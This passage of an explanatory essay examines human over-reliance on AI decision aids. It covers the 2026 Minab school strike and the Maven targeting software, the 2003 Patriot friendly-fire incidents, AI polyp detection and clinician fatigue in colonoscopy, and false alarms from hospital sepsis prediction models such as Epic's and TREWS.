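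The building's change of use was visible from above. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that its separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had its own website.

Nobody has published a final death toll. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count and the UN mission's. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) and TRT World's *One of the most devastating military errors* reported two higher figures in the first weeks after the strike.

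| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Details | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and others | Shalev |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 children | Shalev |
| NPR, March | At least 165 | Civilians | OPB |
| New York Times, March | 175 | Mostly children and staff | TRT World |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Mostly children | Gulf News |

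Sources differ on whom the figure of 168 deaths includes. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers killed, which would make 182 deaths. The UN's human rights chief used 168 for pupils, staff and relatives together, so the higher total may come from someone mistaking the overall death toll for the number of children killed.

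### How the school stayed on the target list

What happened inside the military is known only from anonymous sources. They broadly agree that the target record was out of date.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times account of the records. American planners rely on a database called MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its replacement is years behind schedule. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the target database. Other staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its database entry.

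In July, CNN reported a more serious failure. Three sources said that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts. The New Arab's summary quotes one source as saying, "It was obviously old info."

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry, a Bloomberg investigation published on 18 September and based on accounts from officials involved in the unreleased review. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidate targets, and Maven recommended it for the first day. Some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on the system and expected it to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why they thought it would. Officials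 also blamed bad intelligence and outdated satellite images. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the launch.

The findings remain unpublished. KEYT reports that investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, and that an official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon had still not released the findings when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the case on 26 November in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

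### The dispute over AI's part

Central Command says that its staff used AI tools and that people approved the strikes. Cooper said in March that the tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, also believes that a person made the final decision at Minab. But a person can make the final decision and still rely entirely on the software's recommendation.

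*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) makes the best case for blaming people. Former officers and others familiar with the campaign said the compound was probably a "deliberate" target, one that analysts had chosen in advance and kept on a list built up over decades. They thought the analysts had missed either public information about the school or changes in the satellite images. A simple internet search could have revealed the mistake, and AI software could have run that search for every target.

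Palantir likewise told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Similar mistakes happened before Maven had this role. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people.

Bloomberg's sources put more of the blame on how staff used Maven, but their account is compatible with much of Albergotti's. People could have created the stale record through a clerical error years earlier, and Maven could then have contributed to the attack by picking that record out of a long list for the first day of the war.

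Other critics emphasise the pace. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that the size of the opening assault left less time for further confirmation.

The time reviewers had for each target depends on how many reviewers there were, which nobody has published. Albergotti's sources said that people would normally have looked over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. One team working around the clock for 48 hours would have had less than three minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while fifty teams would have had nearly two and a half hours. The school was a fixed building that had been separate from the base for a decade, so planners could have checked it weeks before the war.

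CNN's sources described warnings that officials bypassed, whereas Bloomberg's described users who expected Maven to warn them. Both accounts could be right if the warnings appeared in a program other than Maven or reached different people. A reviewer who assumes that a record is sound because the software gave no warning makes an omission error. An official who sees a warning and skips the check to save time makes a different mistake, because heeding the warning would have prevented it.

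Maven's logs, earlier versions of the target list and interviews with the reviewers could settle much of this.

| What investigators might find | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| The school was on the first-day list before anyone used Maven | Bad target records, with little contribution from AI |
| Maven added the school, and reviewers opened no recent images because it flagged no problem | Over-reliance on AI |
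| Staff saw alerts about old intelligence and dismissed them | A decision to put speed ahead of checking |
| Reviewers caught more stale records when they had longer for each target | Too little time |

Several of these could be true at once. The comparison in the last row would require data on many targets, including those that reviewers removed. A report on Minab alone could show that the review was short, but not that a longer review would have saved the school.

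### Approving a target from the same stale record

Asking more people to approve a target helps only if they might notice something the others missed. If the database lists the target as a naval facility and every reviewer works from that database, a second or third approval adds almost nothing.

Suppose ten of 1,000 target records are out of date. A reviewer who reads only the records will catch none of the ten. If the reviewer also opens a recent satellite image for one target in ten, and spots 80% of the outdated records among those targets, the overall catch rate is 8%. A second reviewer who independently does the same raises it to only about 15%. A single reviewer who opened an image for every target would catch 80%.

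A reviewer with an old target record has to find newer evidence elsewhere, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI's mark can look at the mammogram again. Several steps could have supplied that newer evidence at Minab.

| Possible check | Evidence it could have added | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the target database | The analyst's 2019 note | The note stayed in an unconnected tool |
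| Acting on alerts about old intelligence | Newer images or reports | Officials bypassed the alerts |
| Target vetting, an optional test of the intelligence | A fresh look at what the building was | Unclear whether anyone requested it |
| Review by civilian-harm specialists | Signs of civilian use | No specialist saw the site in time |
| Automatic search of public maps and websites | The school's own listing | Experts proposed it afterwards |

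The earliest of these checks would have taken the least effort. If the 2019 note had reached the database, every later reviewer would have seen it, however rushed they were. By the last two days, someone would have had to doubt one ordinary-looking record among a thousand. Albergotti notes that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared current images with older ones.

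Jack Shanahan, a retired general, was the first head of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting was a neglected career and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for it. A shortage of staff would limit what an order to check more carefully could achieve.

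Software could do some of the checking. After the strike, according to Torpey, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with them said that they had already caught some anomalies. Such a system could flag too many sound targets and cause alert fatigue, as false alarms do in hospitals. It could also strengthen the habit that Bloomberg's sources described. Now that Maven does check for stale records, reviewers who had assumed it already did might look even less closely at the targets it does not flag.

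### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects and classifies incoming objects and can fire missiles at them with little human involvement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 ten days later, killing its pilot. The British and US governments both published reviews.

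*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system's crew checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They believed they were under attack and fired.

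The inquiry found several causes. The criteria for recognising this kind of missile were too broad, and the battery lacked some of its communications equipment, which cut it off from the wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

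In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of how crews operated the system. Patriot's designers had made it largely automatic because they were preparing for heavy missile attacks, in which people would be too slow. In Iraq, however, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

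Those numbers make even a rare error dangerous. If the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its missile warnings would then be wrong, although it classified 99.99% of friendly flights correctly. A crew that knew only the 99.99% figure would trust the warnings too much.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. At Minab, people already had control, and more of it would not have helped without newer information. The Patriot crew had much more reason to hurry, since a real missile could have killed them within moments. But in both cases, people accepted a machine's output when the independent evidence that could have corrected it was missing or inaccessible.

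Distrusting machines more would not prevent every such tragedy. O'Connor compares Minab's death toll with that of the Iranian airliner shot down in 1988 by the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which killed 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

### Who follows AI advice in security decisions

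Unlike the clinical and legal studies, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a military task. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The researchers varied how competent the adviser sounded.

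People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to advice from an AI. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate how much they know. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the description of the adviser's competence also affected whether people changed their answers.

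This pattern would fit the claim that some of Maven's users expected it to detect stale records. They may have known enough to be impressed by the system without knowing what it left unchecked. This is speculation, because nobody has published a test of what those users knew. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, whereas military staff have training and a chain of command. Even so, a short course that spends less time on a system's limits than on its abilities might move a novice from mild distrust to over-reliance.

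### Early AI targeting in Somalia

A single strike can't show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous for civilians overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which the monitoring group Airwars published on 18 November, examined a longer record in Somalia, where American special forces began using Project Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. It found that civilian harm increased after the software arrived, and found no evidence that the software reduced it.

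A before-and-after comparison can't show that the software caused the increase. In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes grew. More strikes can kill more civilians even if each strike kills fewer on average. If 20 strikes killed 10 civilians in one year and 50 strikes killed 20 in a later year, deaths would double while deaths per strike fell from 0.5 to 0.4. The places under attack, the militants' tactics and the quality of casualty reports may also have changed.

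A better test would compare strikes that used the software with similar strikes from the same period that did not. The number of strikes that Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified. The analysis therefore gives good reason to doubt claims that early AI targeting is known to have protected civilians, but much weaker reason to conclude that it increased civilian deaths.

Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which the software probably did matter. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. On Barakat's account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander could not tell from the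 detection who was inside.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths have often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up this type of error. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. Without those checks, a military can't tell whether its tools are making strikes safer.

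## Endoscopists over a working day: tiredness, AI detection and lost skill

Even people who have enough time for each decision may do worse after hours of making them. Colonoscopy is useful for studying this because doctors repeat the same visual search many times a day and hospitals record how often the doctors find something.

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while looking for polyps, which are growths on the lining. The doctor removes adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In earlier research, each additional percentage point in this rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of interval cancer.

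Computer-aided detection analyses the video during withdrawal and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, but it can't flag a polyp that the camera never shows. The doctor then decides whether each marked area is a polyp. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which such a system raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

### Early and late sessions in Wuhan

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, reanalysed 1,780 colonoscopies from two randomised trials at a hospital in Wuhan, China. They called a procedure early if it ended before 11 am or between 1 and 3 pm, and late if it ended between 11 am and 1 pm or between 3 and 5 pm. The trials tested one AI that flagged polyps and another that monitored the scope's withdrawal, warning doctors when they moved too fast or the camera slipped past part of the bowel.

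| AI assistance | Detection rate, early | Detection rate, late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Polyp detection only | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Withdrawal monitoring only | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Both | 27.8% | 35.4% |
| All AI groups combined | 23.0% | 22.1% |

Lu and colleagues concluded that AI could overcome the decline over a session. That is true of the AI groups combined, but for doctors who had only polyp detection, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about twice as high early in the session as late, not much below the ratio of 2.4 for doctors without AI. The decline with polyp detection alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), mainly because the late group had only 102 patients.

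Detection stayed steady when the AI monitored the withdrawal. Doctors may therefore have missed polyps late in a session partly because they hurried or left areas unseen, which a system that only marks polyps on the screen can't correct. The groups are too small to be sure.

The trials randomly assigned patients to AI or no AI, but not to a time of day. Patients who had late procedures were slightly younger and less likely to have come for routine screening. Lu and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but there may have been others. The figure for late procedures without AI is also based on only 15 patients with adenomas.

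Without AI, the doctors' adenoma detection rate rose from 9% at 8 am to 17% at 10 am, then fell to 3% at noon. In the last hour of the afternoon they found no adenomas in 54 patients. Tiredness could explain those falls, but nobody measured it, and the doctors may also have been hurrying to finish before lunch or the end of the day.

### Later studies disagree

Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, found the opposite pattern in 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. Without AI, the detection rate was 39.4% in a doctor's first three procedures of the day and 40.9% in later ones. With AI, it fell from 49.9% to 39.9%.

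Two smaller pieces of evidence are closer to the Wuhan results. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2025), a trial that assigned patients by a method close to random, found a somewhat larger benefit from AI after noon. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis* (2023) followed two doctors. One gained more in the morning and the other in the afternoon, but none of the gains was statistically significant.

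| Study | Gain from AI earlier in the day | Gain from AI later in the day |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, all AI groups combined | 9.2 points | 16.4 points |
| 2025 trial | 11.0 points | 15.6 points |
| Two-doctor study, first doctor | 11.6 points | 8.6 points |
| Two-doctor study, second doctor | 6.1 points | 13.1 points |
| Montreal | 10.5 points | −1.0 points |

Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors developed alert fatigue, paying less attention to the boxes after hours of seeing them. However, they did not randomise who had AI or report how doctors responded to individual boxes. The 11.5-point difference between the fall with AI and the slight rise without it could also be due to chance, since the confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 6 points.

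Radiologists may also tire over a shift. Lu and colleagues cite a review in which radiologists missed more abnormalities and raised more false alarms later in the day. In a 1997 study of mammogram reading, the share of abnormal cases that radiologists recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. Neither finding shows whether AI would prevent the decline.

### Three kinds of tiredness

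People who have lost sleep may perform badly from the first case of the day. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, can decline during a long session even in someone who slept well. Decision fatigue is the more disputed idea that making many decisions depletes people, so that they fall back on the easiest option. Endoscopists mainly need vigilance to find polyps, so decision fatigue is better tested in judges who hear one case after another.

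*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) is the best-known evidence for decision fatigue. It covers 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges chose the easier option of leaving things as they were. Favourable rulings averaged 7.4 minutes and unfavourable ones 5.2.

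This explanation depends on the order of cases being arbitrary. Danziger and colleagues argued that it was, because the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and judges chose their breaks without knowing the details of the next case. Critics who interviewed people involved in the hearings learned that prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation.

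Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never tires could produce a similar pattern. He simulated a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break. With five minutes left, 46% of the unfavourable cases would fit but only 12% of the favourable ones. Since 36% of all rulings were favourable, the share among cases that fit would be

**(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%**

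The judge would hear longer cases, which more often end in favourable rulings, after the break, and this would raise the share of favourable rulings at the start of the next session. To do this, the judge would need to know roughly how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say the judges did not. Glöckner's simulation shows that the pattern could arise without fatigue, but does not show that it did. He also cites a study in which 23 laboratories tried to reproduce the mental depletion effect with 2,142 participants and found almost no effect.

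### Nurses near the end of a shift

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided the problem of case order. They studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line who used a five-level scale to rate how urgently each caller needed care. In the early afternoon, calls went almost at random to nurses finishing a morning shift or starting an afternoon one. The morning nurses had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked 0.6 hours and taken about four.

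Before obtaining the data, the researchers predicted that the more tired nurses would choose their own usual rating for that type of problem more often, and would give higher ratings to be safe. They tested both predictions in this overlap between shifts, and again by comparing calls before and after breaks. None of the four tests supported decision fatigue.

Andersson and colleagues reported that the results were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had one. That ratio partly reflects their statistical assumptions, which allowed for effects far larger than a five-level scale permits and so made a small effect look like no effect. The estimated difference is more informative than the ratio. Morning nurses' ratings were 0.07 levels higher, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.15. That range is compatible with a small effect of fatigue but not a large one.

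Across all calls, the share that nurses rated most urgent rose from 14.8% at about 8 am to 19.3% at about 6 pm. Decision fatigue could explain the rise, but so could evening callers having different problems from morning callers. The same objection applies to the colonoscopy studies, since patients examined at different times of day may also differ.

The Swedish results don't rule out that endoscopists get worse over the day. Talking to a caller is very different from watching a video for polyps, and the nurses had software to guide their questions. Andersson and colleagues also measured only whether the nurses' ratings changed, not whether they were right. If tired nurses made more mistakes in both directions, the average rating could stay the same.

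### Finding polyps after getting used to AI

Doctors may also lose skill if they come to depend on AI. Sánchez reviews a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% before they began using AI in other procedures to 22.4% afterwards. If the link between detection rate and interval cancer applies to falls as well as rises, a lasting six-point fall would mean about a 20% higher risk of interval cancer.

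In eye-tracking research, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they had computer-aided detection. One possible reason for the result is that doctors keep this habit and search less thoroughly when the AI is absent. But Budzyń's study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a reason for further research, not as proof of lost skill.

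Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no significant loss of skill in a trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
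|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For the less experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp after the AI was gone were 1.03 times the odds before it was introduced (95% interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Both figures allow for differences between the doctors but not between their patients. The equivalent figure in Budzyń's study was 0.69, which is below both intervals, so a loss that large is unlikely in the Norwegian group.

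Both results could be right. Budzyń's doctors were using AI in some procedures and not in others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors had gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The trial also did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, which AI helps most with, so it could have missed a loss of skill at finding them. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their patients were older in the last phase, so either change could have hidden a loss.

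Pedersen and colleagues cite another, three-year study in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after they began using it. Trainees may even benefit from AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six Polish endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later had better results when working independently. With so few doctors and no random assignment, the difference may have come from the doctors themselves rather than their training.

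### Giving a tired person fewer cases

If accuracy does fall over a session, a hospital could give people fewer cases as they tire. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, developed a program called FALCON that sends each case either to a person or to an AI. It considers both the case and how many the person has already judged. The person's accuracy follows an assumed curve, which rises during a short warm-up and then declines:

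**accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *m*)))**

Here *n* is the number of cases the person has judged, *m* is the value of *n* at which half the decline has happened, and *k* sets how steep the decline is. One of the paper's example curves starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls toward a floor of 70%, with *k* = 0.1. In a session of 100 cases, the peak comes after five cases and *m* is 37.5.

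| Cases already judged | Person's accuracy on the next case |
|---|---|
| 10 | 98% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 45 | 80% |
| 60 | 73% |

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and all cases are equally hard. Out of 100 cases, a person working alone gets about 81 right and the AI alone gets 80, so a rule that compares only these averages would send every case to the person. But suppose the person's accuracy drops below the AI's after 45 cases. If the AI takes over at that point, the person gets about 41 of the first 45 right and the AI gets 44 of the other 55, for a total of about 85.

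FALCON also learns which cases are hard for the AI, so it can reserve the person's effort for them. In tests on images of colon tissue, its accuracy averaged 84.1% across different ways of dividing the work, compared with 83.2% for the best method that assumed people never tire.

Zhang and colleagues simulated all the human decisions in these tests from the assumed curves, including one based on the 1997 mammogram study. They also assumed that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session. A wrong curve could make decisions worse. If the person in the example actually stayed 92% accurate all day, giving the last 55 cases to the AI would result in six or seven fewer correct answers.

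This approach suits work such as reading scans, where the AI can take over a whole case, but a colonoscopy still needs a doctor to steer the camera. Shorter shifts may be a simpler remedy for colonoscopy. Lu and colleagues cite studies in which detection did not decline when endoscopists worked three-hour shifts or had 45 minutes for each procedure, but they note that busy hospitals may not be able to arrange this.

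## Sepsis warnings in hospitals: when most alarms are false

The Montreal researchers could only suspect that endoscopists had begun to ignore the AI's boxes. Alert fatigue is easier to study in hospital sepsis warnings, because most of them are false and hospitals can count how many staff acknowledge.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that develops when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. About 10% of the patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with 0.4% of the others. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids promptly are more likely to survive, but early signs such as a fast pulse also occur in many less serious illnesses.

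Older warning systems applied fixed rules. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital where an alert appeared whenever a patient met two general criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. A prediction model instead learns from past patients' records which combinations of measurements, test results and treatments tended to come before sepsis. The model Wong and colleagues tested scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, the system alerts staff.

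### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis. The model flags 60% of them and correctly leaves 85% of the other patients alone. Out of 2,000 patients, 100 have sepsis and the model flags 60 of them. It also flags 15% of the remaining 1,900, which is 285 people. Only 60 of the 345 alerts are true, or about 17%. In general,

**share of alerts that are true = *p*·*c* / [*p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*f*]**

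where *p* is the share of patients with sepsis, *c* is the share of those patients the model flags, and *f* is the share of other patients it flags by mistake. The same model would be right in half of its alerts on a ward where 20% of patients had sepsis, and in only 4% where 1% did.

A hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more cases. The table shows this trade-off for the example, assuming the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width.

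| Threshold | Sepsis cases flagged | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 20 | 627 | 11% |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 285 | 17% |
| High | 40 | 60 | 114 | 26% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 20 more cases and adds about nine false alarms for each. Lowering it again catches another 20 and adds about 17 false alarms for each. At every threshold, either most alerts are false or the system misses most cases.

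The absence of an alert is also weak reassurance. At the middle threshold, 40 of the 1,655 patients without an alert (2.4%) have sepsis, about half the average rate. A nurse who stops looking for sepsis because there is no alert risks an omission error.

### When ignoring an alert is sensible

If each alert takes five minutes to check, the staff in the example spend about half an hour for each true case. That seems well worth it for a disease that kills one patient in ten. But an alert helps only if the staff didn't already suspect sepsis. If they already suspected it in 50 of the 60 patients, the same 345 checks would uncover only ten new cases, and each would take nearly three hours that staff on a busy ward would otherwise spend on other patients.

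Early versions of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool from the medical records software company Epic Systems, may often have flagged patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That fell to 63% with only the data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only the data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment.

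Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. This may reflect alert fatigue, but the figure doesn't show which alerts they ignored. Suppose the staff in the example responded to 13% of their 345 alerts, or 45. They could respond to 45 of the 60 true alerts if they chose well, but only about eight if they dismissed alerts without looking.

To tell these apart, a hospital would have to compare how often staff respond to true and false alerts. Staff who judge alerts well respond much more often to the true ones, while fatigued staff respond to both at more similar rates. Someone may also skip a warning to save time, as officials reportedly did with old target records before the Minab strike.

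### The Epic model, before and after its revision

Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, much worse than the company had reported. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so a coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model missed about two thirds of the sepsis cases.

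The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to identify sepsis or when it began. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests in which the area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

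Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of the original's statistical method, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions at four health systems, setting the threshold at each so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases. The new version did better at all four. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Of the patients it flagged, 13% to 26% had sepsis, up from 7% to 14%.

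| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Other patients correctly left alone | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case starting within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Typical warning before sepsis began | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

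Michigan's results are close to the worked example. The fourth row looks much worse than the third because it counts every score above the threshold, and a patient whose score stays high can add another every 15 minutes. It also counts an alert as true only if sepsis begins within 12 hours.

The second version seems to do more than flag patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. When the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a blood lactate test or a culture, the area under the curve fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases this version caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order.

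These figures may still make the model look better than it is. Staff were already seeing the new alerts, and an alert could prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues note that the sepsis rate did not change when the new version arrived, which is some evidence against this. They also had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

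In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### TREWS: an alert that clinicians answered

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) with continuing advice from nurses and intensive-care doctors. Henry, Adams and colleagues studied its use at five hospitals and reported in 2022 that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. A confirmation doesn't prove that the patient had sepsis, but the rate suggests that far more of these alerts seemed worth acting on. Albert Wu, who worked on the research, says in the American Medical Association article *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that most earlier systems were wrong much more often than right and that "false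 alarms undermine confidence".

The gap between 89% and the 13% for Epic's alerts can't be attributed to accuracy alone. Evaluating an alert may not mean the same as acknowledging one, and the two systems also differed in training data, definition of sepsis and support from hospitals.

Adams and colleagues then looked at whether a quick response was linked to survival. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for symptoms and severity, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Those patients' first antibiotic order also came nearly two hours sooner.

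Nobody assigned patients at random to a prompt or a late response. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that patients with late responses may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could affect their survival with or without an alert. Suppose the alert has no effect, but 12% of septic patients die on well-staffed wards and 20% on overstretched ones.

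| Ward | Confirmed within three hours | Deaths | Confirmed later or never | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well staffed | 800 | 96 | 200 | 24 |
| Overstretched | 400 | 80 | 600 | 120 |
| Total | 1,200 | 176 (14.7%) | 800 | 144 (18.0%) |

Mortality is 3.3 points lower after a prompt response, the same gap as in the real study, even though the alert saved nobody. Adjusting for how ill the patients were would not correct for a difference in staffing. Doctors may also confirm an alert faster when the signs of sepsis are obvious, and those patients may be easier to treat. The bias could be in the opposite direction if the sickest patients get the fastest attention. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the TREWS research a trial that showed reduced mortality, which is too strong because the study only observed who responded quickly.

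### Trials of sepsis alerts

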